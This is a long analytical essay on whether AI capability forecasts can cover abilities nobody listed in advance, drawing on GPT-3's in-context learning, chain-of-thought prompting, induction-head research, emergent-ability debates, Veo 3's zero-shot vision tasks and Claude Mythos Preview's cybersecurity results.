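OpenAI was more ambitious the following year. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that GPT-2's results were far inferior to those of fine-tuned models. But loss was improving smoothly with scale, and it correlated well with performance on many tasks. Because in-context learning requires a model to absorb many skills into its weights, they thought it plausible that this ability would show similarly strong gains with scale. To test this, they trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models for comparison. They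 left fine-tuning to future work.

The results supported the hypothesis. On average across 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size and few-shot performance rose faster, so larger models gained more from examples. Brown and colleagues caution that this average is only a heuristic, not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. Results varied a lot between tests. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, then the best result for a model answering without reference material. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering about a document, examples made much less difference. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without them and 85.0 with them, while GPT-2 had scored 55. Few-shot prompting worked poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows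 from another.

The hypothesis predicted a direction but fell short of a capability forecast, because OpenAI did not publish an expected score on any of these tests before training. The researchers also wrote the paper containing it after they knew the results, so on its own it could be a rationalisation. That is unlikely, because the GPT-2 paper had already described the idea and reported a trend at small scale.

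### "Nor anticipated to arise"

The standard account comes from the Stanford paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which described GPT-3's in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, and nothing in the training objective specifically rewarded in-context learning. The ability was not purely accidental, though, because the GPT-2 team had chosen its web pages partly for the demonstrations they contained.

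The second half is hard to reconcile with the record. The Stanford researchers cite the GPT-3 paper, whose introduction presents stronger in-context learning as the hypothesis under test. Perhaps they meant that hardly anyone outside OpenAI expected it, or that nobody expected it to work so well. Either could be true, but neither is what they wrote. A more accurate summary comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, who write that people noted the ability in GPT-2 and began to pay significant attention to it with GPT-3. (Several of them, including Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, had worked on GPT-3, so they are not neutral.)

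A later chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* makes a different and better claim, that conventional evaluation on tasks offered no clear way to identify in-context learning and that somebody apparently had to interact with the model directly. At the time, testers normally fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of a task and then measured its accuracy. A tester who did this for every existing benchmark would never have put an example in a prompt, and so would have missed the ability, which shows up only when somebody compares scores with and without examples.

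OpenAI used ordinary benchmarks to measure in-context learning, but only because its researchers already had the idea. Benchmarks could confirm the capability, but they probably would not have led researchers to the idea.

Neither OpenAI paper could list every use of in-context learning, because a user can define a new task in a sentence. Brown and colleagues tested a few novel tasks, such as unscrambling words and using an invented word after a single definition. They had foreseen a general method of giving a model tasks, but mostly left users to discover what those tasks would be.

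### Was the signal already in the loss curves?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), published a few months before the GPT-3 paper, includes a seemingly relevant measurement of average loss at each position in a 1,024-token context. For a model of fixed size, loss fell as a power law in position, so the thousandth token was easier to predict than the tenth. Larger models did better at every position except the first and improved faster over the early tokens. The researchers took this to suggest that larger models can detect patterns from less context.

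In a loose sense this is already in-context learning, since the model predicts better the more it has read. Olsson and colleagues treat this as one meaning of the term and few-shot learning of specific tasks as the other. They prefer the loss-based meaning for their own research because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledge that it does not isolate particular behaviours.

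That drawback matters a lot here because loss can fall with position for ordinary reasons. After a page of text, a model has information about the language, the subject and the names of the people involved. The researchers who first plotted the curves noted that they might just reflect long-range correlations in language. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), found a similar trend across the frames of a video but nothing like it in images, where the loss is largest for the first pixels and near the centre. The shape of the curve therefore depends heavily on the data.

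The loss-based measure also misses the growth that made GPT-3 remarkable. Olsson and colleagues defined an in-context learning score as

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where the two terms are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In trained models of many different sizes, the score was about 0.4 nats, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Only models with a single layer fell well short. A larger model has a lower loss at both positions, so the difference between them can stay the same. If one model's losses were 3.4 and 3.0 and a better model's were 2.4 and 2.0, both would score 0.4. Olsson and colleagues point out that the same gain may be harder to achieve from a better starting point, so a constant score could conceal some improvement. But nobody looking at that score alone would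 have guessed that few-shot accuracy climbs steeply with size.

Someone already considering few-shot prompting could have found these curves encouraging, but anyone else was unlikely to get the idea from them. The researchers warned that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", a point that Ganguli and colleagues later developed at length.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

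Chain-of-thought prompting is a better example of something nobody had listed. The user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so it doesn't have to produce the whole answer at once.

The first people to discover chain-of-thought prompting seem to have been players of the game AI Dungeon. According to Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did*, anonymous users of the message board 4chan found in July 2020 that GPT-3 did much better at mathematics and logic when they made a character in the game narrate each step of the solution. The technique then spread through Twitter, Reddit and the forum LessWrong. In January 2022, a Google team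 led by Jason Wei published the paper that gave it its usual name. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues showed that it could work without worked examples, using an instruction to think step by step.

Virtual Uncle's article is openly partisan about who deserves the credit, but it is not the only evidence. The early LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes getting more out of GPT-3 by prompting it in stages, and a later commenter called it an early example of inner monologue in a language model. One participant in the discussion recalled that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they had almost given up several times. Bowman's statement that the discovery came several months after GPT-3's wide release refers to researchers, and users appear to have made it earlier.

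If the first user reports date from 2020, about eighteen months passed before Wei's paper, and GPT-3 had the ability the whole time. The delay also shows how a forecast can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI had chosen to test arithmetic, but its zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings varied only the number of examples. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-3's arithmetic score in those settings would have underestimated what the model could do with a better prompt. Because the same technique helps with many kinds of problem, a single discovery about elicitation can make many forecasts too low at once.

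### Explanations that came later

One explanation for in-context learning is the statistics of the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters paired with labels. Transformers are the type of network used for GPT-2, GPT-3 and most later language models. A network could either memorise each character's label in its weights or read the label off earlier examples in the sequence. It learned to use the examples when the data were "bursty", meaning a character tended to recur within a sequence, and when there were many rare characters. With few characters and evenly spread data, it tended to memorise the labels instead.

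Ordinary text is also bursty. The name of a minor character may appear fifty times in one novel and almost nowhere else, so a model that tracks what it has just read can predict the name much better than one that relies only on what it memorized in training. Unlike the GPT-2 team's reasoning, this argument doesn't require the text to contain demonstrations of tasks. Someone might have used it to predict in-context learning from the training data before anyone trained a large model, but only if they had thought to ask about in-context learning.

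Other researchers looked inside the network at attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson and colleagues studied a kind called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the one before it. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed A and copy it.

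"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The in-context learning score jumps in the same window, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. The change makes a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas the paper notes that the effect of learning arithmetic would be microscopic. After the change, a model tested on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* was better at predicting "The Dursleys" when the phrase recurred, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

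The evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning is strong for small models that lack the additional processing layers of full-scale models. When the researchers disabled the heads in these small models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. One-layer models normally never develop much in-context learning, but they did when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of two. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, because the researchers did not disable heads in their full-scale models. However, in a 13-billion-parameter model they found heads that copied random sequences and also helped to translate between English, French and German, which makes it more plausible that the same mechanism supports few-shot learning.

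Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, are more cautious and write only that induction heads may be critical for in-context learning. They held parts of a network's internal activity fixed throughout training, which let them identify three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. These circuits also help explain why the timing of the change depends on the data.

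### Forecasting the onset of induction

If one circuit has to form before another, the first might serve as a warning of the second. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this idea more rigorously than earlier research on warning signs, which had rarely measured false alarms or made blind predictions.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. At intervals during training, Howe measured how strongly each network's first layer attended to the previous token. Howe also measured the copying advantage, which is how much better the network predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. The goal was to forecast when the copying advantage would reach 2 nats and stay there for two consecutive measurements. Another 15 networks could not learn induction, either because their training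 text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, so predicting the rise in any of them would be a false alarm.

Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-token signal crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training up to that point. Networks crossed the threshold in almost the same order as they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, by which time the change was under way. Copying ability rose gradually before the jump, but this rise did not help predict when the jump would come. An outside tester watching the networks' behaviour would therefore have learned little, because the useful warning came from the previous-token signal inside the network.

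Howe turned this into a rule that predicted an interval 300 steps wide and then tested it on new runs, fixing the rule in advance for the three blind tests. The last of these used a revised rule:

| Test | Onset within the predicted interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings (not blind) | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
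| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | none |

Howe tried to break the rule that induction begins a fixed 975 steps after the alarm, and succeeded. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay, so the rule could not be right in general. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, induction took about 1.19 times as many steps to appear as the alarm took to sound, and nobody yet knows why.

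A second attempt to make the alarm fail was more successful. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in its own right, then prevented the networks from learning induction. The original alarm still went off in all ten networks. Combining the internal signal with a measure of early copying behaviour removed the false alarms and gave even earlier warnings, but this fix required knowledge of how induction works.

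These results are good evidence that a capability's arrival can be predictable even when it looks sudden, but they have severe limits. The networks were tiny. Published checkpoints from larger models don't include repeated runs with the same settings, so they could show only that the previous-token signal tends to come first. Howe also predicted onset only once training was under way, whereas a developer deciding whether to pay for a training run needs the prediction before it starts.

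Most importantly, Howe already knew what to look for. Years of research, begun after GPT-3 had made in-context learning famous, had identified induction heads and the circuit that precedes them. Howe acknowledges that no such precursor is known for most capabilities of concern. In separate experiments on small networks that generalise long after memorising their training data, Howe tried a family of probes that did not need task labels. These are perhaps the nearest thing in the study to a general-purpose alarm. One initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to have been mostly detecting Howe's own changes to the training set-up.

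### One surprise or many?

There may be less to forecast than the long lists of surprising abilities suggest. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. They call an ability emergent if large models beat random guessing on a task and nobody could have predicted this from smaller models. If they are right, dozens of these surprises may be the result of one that has already happened, in-context learning.

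"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?" tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier researchers had labelled emergent in GPT-3. To exclude in-context learning, the researchers used models without instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses) and gave them no examples. The full-size GPT-3 then showed a clear, unpredictable improvement on only two tasks. One tested the grammar of nonsense words and the other factual knowledge of Hindu mythology, so neither required much reasoning. Two more tasks showed marginal gains. When the researchers put examples back into the prompts of instruction-tuned models, the previously reported abilities returned, which is reasonable evidence that the scoring method had not hidden those abilities in the earlier tests.

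Instruction-tuned models can do many tasks without examples, which seems to be a problem for the theory that their abilities come from in-context learning. Lu and colleagues propose that instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into something like a set of examples, so that it uses in-context learning implicitly. In support, they compared a small instruction-tuned model without examples to a larger, untuned model with them. Of 21 tasks, there were only five on which one model clearly beat chance and the other did not.

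This second argument is weak, since two very different models may succeed on the same tasks simply because those tasks are easier. Lu and colleagues leave the proposed mechanism to future work, so the overlap is most of their evidence for it.

The first experiment is more convincing, but its conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Even without examples, GPT-3 beat chance on 13 of the 22 tasks. These included questions about social situations and about what a speaker was implying, which the researchers judged impossible to answer from memory. They did not count these abilities as emergent because smaller models showed a predictable trend. This definition is sensible for studying sudden jumps, but it leaves out unlisted abilities that improve smoothly, such as recommending films.

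The result also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Lu and colleagues count a prompt with no examples as excluding it. Brown and colleagues used the term for learning from instructions as well as examples, so by their definition the experiment still allowed in-context learning. Without examples, an untuned model may fail partly because it has not identified the intended task. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewording prompts and checking outputs by hand, which helps but cannot rule it out.

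Their strongest claims are about safety. They reason that in-context learning is predictable, and therefore not a threat, because small models already have it to some degree. They extend their findings to GPT-4 and more complex models without testing them. But GPT-3's sudden jump in three-digit addition came from few-shot prompts, so in-context learning can itself produce surprises on particular tasks. The failures they recorded also proved temporary. GPT-3 could not solve the grade-school mathematics problems in their experiment, but current frontier models solve such problems easily.

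Lu and colleagues may still be right that one mechanism lies behind many abilities, but this would be of limited help to forecasters, because knowing the mechanism does not reveal all its uses. OpenAI had named in-context learning and measured it on 42 benchmarks by the time it published the GPT-3 paper, yet people playing a fantasy game were apparently the ones who discovered that the model was better at arithmetic when it showed its working.

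## The argument that forecasts reach only chosen targets

A forecaster has to name a task before predicting a score on it, and people have repeatedly found that large models can do things nobody had named. This suggests a general argument about what capability forecasts can cover. It has four premises:

1. A quantitative forecast needs a task and a scoring rule.
2. Any list of tasks made before training is finite and reflects what its authors thought of.
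3. Trained models acquire capabilities that are not on the list.
4. Neither the trend in loss nor the results on listed tasks reveal those other capabilities.

If all four premises are true, even a perfect set of forecasts leaves out part of what the next model will be able to do. Better curve-fitting would not help, because the omission comes from what the forecaster chose to predict. But some premises are weaker than others, and some matter less than they first appear to.

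### Can anyone forecast without naming a task?

A quantitative forecast needs, almost by definition, a task and a scoring rule, because a score has to measure performance on something. This holds even for loss, which is the score on the task of predicting text, and for an average over a hundred benchmarks, which somebody chose.

Forecasters could also predict how many new abilities will turn up, without naming any of them. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A developer might predict that users will report at least five untested abilities within six months of a model's release, and plan its own testing accordingly.

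But insurers have long records of past fires and agree on what a fire is. Nobody seems to have kept a comparable record of unlisted capabilities, and it is unclear how to count them. Translating from French and translating from German are two capabilities under the domain definition and probably one under the latent-factor definition. Without a rule for counting capabilities, nobody could tell whether the developer's prediction had come true.

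People can also expect a capability without putting a number on it, as OpenAI did when it hypothesised that few-shot learning would improve with scale. The premise therefore applies only to quantitative forecasts. A developer without one may still have a fairly good idea of which capabilities to expect.

### BIG-bench and the case for a longer list

A finite list of tasks might still cover nearly everything that matters, if it is a good one. BIG-bench was the most ambitious early attempt at such a list. Several hundred researchers contributed to the published version, which has 204 tasks (slightly more than Bowman's count) on subjects including linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, biology, physics, social bias and software development. The organisers wanted to probe the existing capabilities of language models and extrapolate future ones.

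*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested extrapolation within an existing list of tasks, using 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On randomly chosen results held back from training, its typical error was under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores. It accounted for only 86% when the researchers held back every result for certain pairings of model family and task.

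The network also predicted performance well on tasks that earlier researchers had singled out for sudden improvements, accounting for 94% of the variation on those tasks and 95% on the rest. One of the most predictable tasks, a modified form of arithmetic, was known for its sharp jump in performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network had learned about the jump from similar experiments, such as those with other models or a different number of examples. A developer training the most capable model has no such experiments to learn from, because no other model has made the jump yet.

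So scores on listed tasks can be quite predictable, but the results also suggest that listing a task is not enough to make it forecastable. Ye and colleagues sensibly excluded tasks on which every model scored zero, since a predictor can't learn anything from them, but this means the hardest tasks may be useless to a forecaster until some model begins to succeed at them. Like OpenAI's tests of GPT-3, the records also distinguish prompts only by the number of worked examples, so they can't show whether a prompt used chain-of-thought. Choosing which tasks to test therefore also involves choosing how to elicit them, though testers often leave that second choice unstated.

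The natural response is to write a longer list of tasks, which would help because every added task removes one possible surprise. BIG-bench already covers far more than the two tasks for which OpenAI published GPT-4 forecasts, and people could write ten thousand tasks instead of two hundred.

However, a longer list of tasks is not necessarily much broader. Ye and colleagues searched for small subsets of BIG-bench that could be used to predict the scores on all the other tasks. They found one that was as informative as BIG-bench Hard, a widely used subset, but a third of its size. Diverse tasks were particularly valuable. Many of the tasks must therefore overlap in what they measure, and contributors with similar backgrounds will presumably keep proposing similar tasks.

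Tasks can also be combined. There are 20,706 ways to choose two of the 204 tasks and about 1.4 million ways to choose three. Most of these combinations would be pointless, and a model's performance on many of the others would follow from its performance on the parts. But useful work usually combines several skills, as when someone reads a contract in one language, checks the sums in it and writes a reply in another. No one can test more than a small fraction of such combinations, so adding tasks to the list narrows the gap between what models can do and what is measured but does not close it.

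### Sixty-two tasks for a video model

Veo 3, which Google announced in May 2025, generates eight-second videos from a text prompt and, optionally, a starting image. Most people would think of it as a tool for making film clips. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it was also a general-purpose vision system. To have it solve a maze, for example, they gave it a picture of the maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green circle.

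The Google DeepMind researchers tried 62 tasks in this way. They generated twelve videos for each and judged for themselves whether the model had succeeded. The tasks included sharpening blurred photographs, predicting which objects float, removing backgrounds, using tools and completing visual sequences. They point out that video models learn partly by removing noise from images, but that developers do not explicitly train them to do the other classic vision tasks in the study, such as finding edges.

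They also ran more rigorous tests on seven tasks, usually allowing up to ten attempts:

- On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 found a legal path in at least one of ten attempts 78% of the time. Its predecessor Veo 2, announced five months earlier, managed 14%.
- When asked to line up all the animals in a picture so that someone could count them, Veo 3 got the number right up to 93% of the time, while Veo 2 did no better than chance.
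- On edge detection, Veo 3's best attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. The researchers noticed that Veo 3 lost points partly for drawing real edges that the human annotators had left out.
- At separating objects from one another, it scored 0.74, about the same as a leading image-editing model but below a specialised system.

This is good evidence that a model can acquire many abilities its developers did not aim for. It is weaker evidence that Veo 3 could do these things reliably. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has an ability, and a best-of-ten score can make an unreliable model look good. If a model solves a maze with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is

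$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

This reaches 78% when p is only 14%. If some mazes were much easier than others, the average success rate per attempt must have been higher than 14%, but could still have been quite low.

Guo, Chen and colleagues were more sceptical in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025). They tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning, generating six videos per prompt. Five experts picked the cases, which became a benchmark called MME-CoF. Veo 3 could trace short paths with few branches, but it failed almost every time on long routes with many. It could usually find a prominent object but not a tiny one, and it often produced impossible shapes when asked to fold or rotate solid figures. They concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

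The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The first mostly measured whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, and the second how reliably it did so. If a capability has to be reliable to count, Veo 3 had some of the 62 and only early forms of others.

The video model in the Google study may also not have acquired all of these abilities itself. Users reach Veo through a service in which a language model rewrites their prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found, though, that a language model on its own could not reliably solve the mazes from a picture. Results also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns, so a tester with an unlucky prompt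 might have concluded that the ability was missing.

It seems unlikely that anyone had registered a forecast of how well a video generator would solve mazes, though Google may have had private tests. The 62 tasks are strikingly ordinary. Researchers have studied edge detection for decades, and children solve mazes. Anyone could have listed these tasks before Google trained Veo 3, but few people thought to try them on a video generator. Once Wiedemer and colleagues had tested both Veo 2 and Veo 3, they had the start of a trend that a forecaster could extend.

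### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the main reason as the model's skill at cybersecurity, including finding weaknesses in software and working out how an attacker could use them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently.

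Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting weaknesses than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on one test of exploitation, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic's researchers repeated the test.

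Claude Mythos Preview's gains in cybersecurity came in one of the most closely watched areas in AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had been tracking cyber capabilities since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute described this as a step up at a time when performance was already improving rapidly.

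So the surprise was mainly how capable the model was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This estimate mostly concerns exploiting known weaknesses. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a big advance at discovering new ones, because companies also began spending much more on looking for them around the time they got access to it.

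Anthropic also examined whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in general ability. It combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score and found that the recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the researchers placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic acknowledges that it had few data points, that the error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large and that most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. It credits the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from earlier AI models. That attribution rests largely on interviews with the people involved, and Anthropic concedes that it is the part of its case it can least support publicly.

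In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi thinks the jump should not have surprised anyone. Mythos was larger than its predecessors, so it should have been above a trend based only on time. In his view, the real break was that Anthropic had learned to train a model of that size usefully. If he is right, a forecast based on size or compute might have been much more accurate than one based on time.

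However, tracking cybersecurity did not guarantee adequate tests. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so they could not measure how capable it was. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark of exploitation was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. Two harder benchmarks appeared over the following weeks. On one, Mythos Preview succeeded completely in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model tested in the same set-up succeeded completely in any.

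This somewhat blurs the line between surprises about how strong a capability is and surprises about which capabilities appear. A list with an entry for "cybersecurity" clearly included Mythos Preview's skills. But a forecasting target also needs a scoring rule, and no suitable public test existed for the hardest part of the work. Broader entries make a list seem more complete, but they are less useful for forecasting.

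Even a coarse entry was useful, though. Because Anthropic was already testing for cybersecurity skills, it found them before deciding on a release and restricted access as a result. By contrast, outsiders didn't learn that Veo 3 could solve mazes until months after the model was announced, though the delay did no harm because the ability was harmless.

Veo 3 is the stronger of the two cases for the premise that trained models acquire unlisted capabilities. Together with film recommendation, the prediction of reoffending and GPT-3's programming, it makes the premise hard to deny. None of these cases shows how many unlisted capabilities a typical model has.

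### Would smoother metrics make surprises predictable?

Some researchers think that much of the apparent unpredictability comes from how people score models' answers. The dispute is mainly about emergent abilities, a term that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized for abilities that nobody could predict from smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such abilities appear suddenly only because testers use scores that give no credit for nearly right answers.

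Suppose the task is to multiply two five-digit numbers whose product has ten digits, and that a model writes one digit per token. A tester marks an answer correct only if all ten digits are right. If ℓ is the model's average loss on each digit of the correct answer, the probability of getting one digit right is about e to the power −ℓ. Treating the digits as independent, the probability of getting them all right is

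$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-\ell}\right)^{10} = e^{-10\ell}.$$

Now suppose that the loss per digit halves whenever the model becomes ten times larger. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is a simple power law:

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
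| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

A forecaster who has trained only the three smallest models and tested each on 200 questions will probably see accuracies of 0%, 0% and 2%, which could be the start of almost any curve. But the loss per digit has halved twice, and if it keeps halving, accuracy will pass 50% at about 340 billion parameters. The forecaster can therefore use this smoother score to predict the model size at which an apparently sudden ability will appear.

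Multiplication could be forecast only because someone thought to test it. Every number in the table comes from asking models multiplication questions and comparing their output with the correct products. If nobody had written those questions, the models would have improved in the same way, but there would be no multiplication losses to extrapolate, and the general loss would barely reflect the improvement. A better metric improves forecasts only for tasks that someone has already chosen to measure.

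Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that their explanation applies "for a particular task and model family", with the model's outputs held fixed. Within those limits, they have good evidence. They tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden improvements became gradual. When they kept the original marking but used far more questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-bench, they found that over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

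Some jumps in performance remain even when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar collection of exam questions in Chinese. Performance began to improve only after general loss fell below a certain threshold, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or a smooth measure of prediction error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. A threshold like this could help predict when models will start to improve at a task, but finding it requires testing a model that has already crossed it.

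The cybersecurity benchmarks show both the value and the limits of partial credit. One of the two that appeared after Mythos Preview divides the work into 16 steps and scores each separately. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models they tested could manage the earliest steps, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the intermediate ones. The benchmark's designers built it only after Mythos Preview had shown that the field needed it. If it had existed earlier, it might have given forecasters some warning, though possibly a short one.

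### Predicting the wheel

According to an older philosophical argument, some discoveries are impossible to predict in principle. If it applied to AI capabilities, longer lists of targets and better metrics would not help forecasters predict them.

Karl Popper gave one version of this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which criticizes the idea that social science can predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. Anyone who could work out today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods either. He also maintained that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

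Alasdair MacIntyre applied the idea to concepts in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting Popper. He imagines two people in the Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because describing it amounted to inventing it. To predict a radically new concept, a person must already have it, so it is no longer new. MacIntyre concludes that such predictions are incoherent, though historians may be able to explain the innovation afterwards.

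The resemblance to capability forecasting is real, because a forecast needs a task as an input and a forecaster cannot supply a task they have no concept of. If a future model could do something people had no concept of, nobody could have made a quantitative forecast of it.

But the analogy fails because describing the wheel goes a long way towards inventing it, while describing a capability does nothing to give it to a model. People could have described a computer program that writes other programs from plain English long before one existed, and they would still have had to predict when it would arrive and how well it would work.

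A forecaster also needs only the concept of the task, not of the solution. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for as long as 27 years. Anyone could have listed the task of finding an undiscovered weakness, and testers were already tracking closely related skills, even though, as Popper's argument implies, nobody could have listed the weaknesses themselves in advance without discovering them. Similarly, a forecaster can predict that a model will prove a theorem without knowing the proof.

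The examples so far also give little sign of inconceivable abilities. Writing short programs, recommending films, predicting who will reoffend, finding edges in pictures and solving mazes were familiar tasks that people or specialised software had performed for years. Even chain-of-thought prompting, perhaps the closest thing to a new idea, resembles a schoolteacher's advice to show your working. In these cases, forecasters had not thought to try a known task on a new kind of model.

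That is a weaker limit than the one Popper and MacIntyre describe, and people can reduce it by asking experts in many fields what they would want to test, or by trying tasks from one kind of AI on another. Wiedemer and colleagues did the second when they asked whether video models would become general-purpose systems as language models had. Neither method would produce a complete list, but they should catch many familiar tasks that a small team of developers would overlook.

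This evidence is limited because people discover capabilities by testing for things they can imagine. An ability nobody had a concept for would be much harder to notice, so it would rarely appear among the known examples even if such abilities were common. Although many of the known surprises were abilities that people could have imagined but overlooked, this doesn't show that inconceivable abilities are rare.

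This is less worrying because a new method often produces a result people already know about, and forecasters can usually list such results. For example, someone could have listed breaking into a computer as a possible result without being able to imagine how a model would do it. The strict philosophical limit would apply only where people had no way to describe the result.

### What is left of the argument

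The argument now depends mostly on the premise that neither the loss trend nor results on listed tasks reveal performance on unlisted tasks. The premise has strong support for the loss trend, because an average does not determine the individual values behind it. Results on listed tasks are more informative. Ye and colleagues could recover much of the BIG-bench results from a small part of the benchmark, so performance on different tasks tends to move together. If an unlisted task resembles the listed ones closely enough, a forecaster may be able to predict performance on it without testing it directly, though how often this works is an empirical question.

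The argument supports the limited conclusion that a forecast made from a fixed list covers only the tasks on that list, at the difficulty the tests can measure and with the prompts that testers tried. The model will probably be able to do other things too, most of which someone could have listed but nobody did. Even a perfectly accurate forecast is no guide to those things unless separate evidence connects them to what the forecaster measured. Because such evidence may exist, the argument does not rule out forecasting unlisted capabilities.

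## Predicting performance on tasks that have no test results

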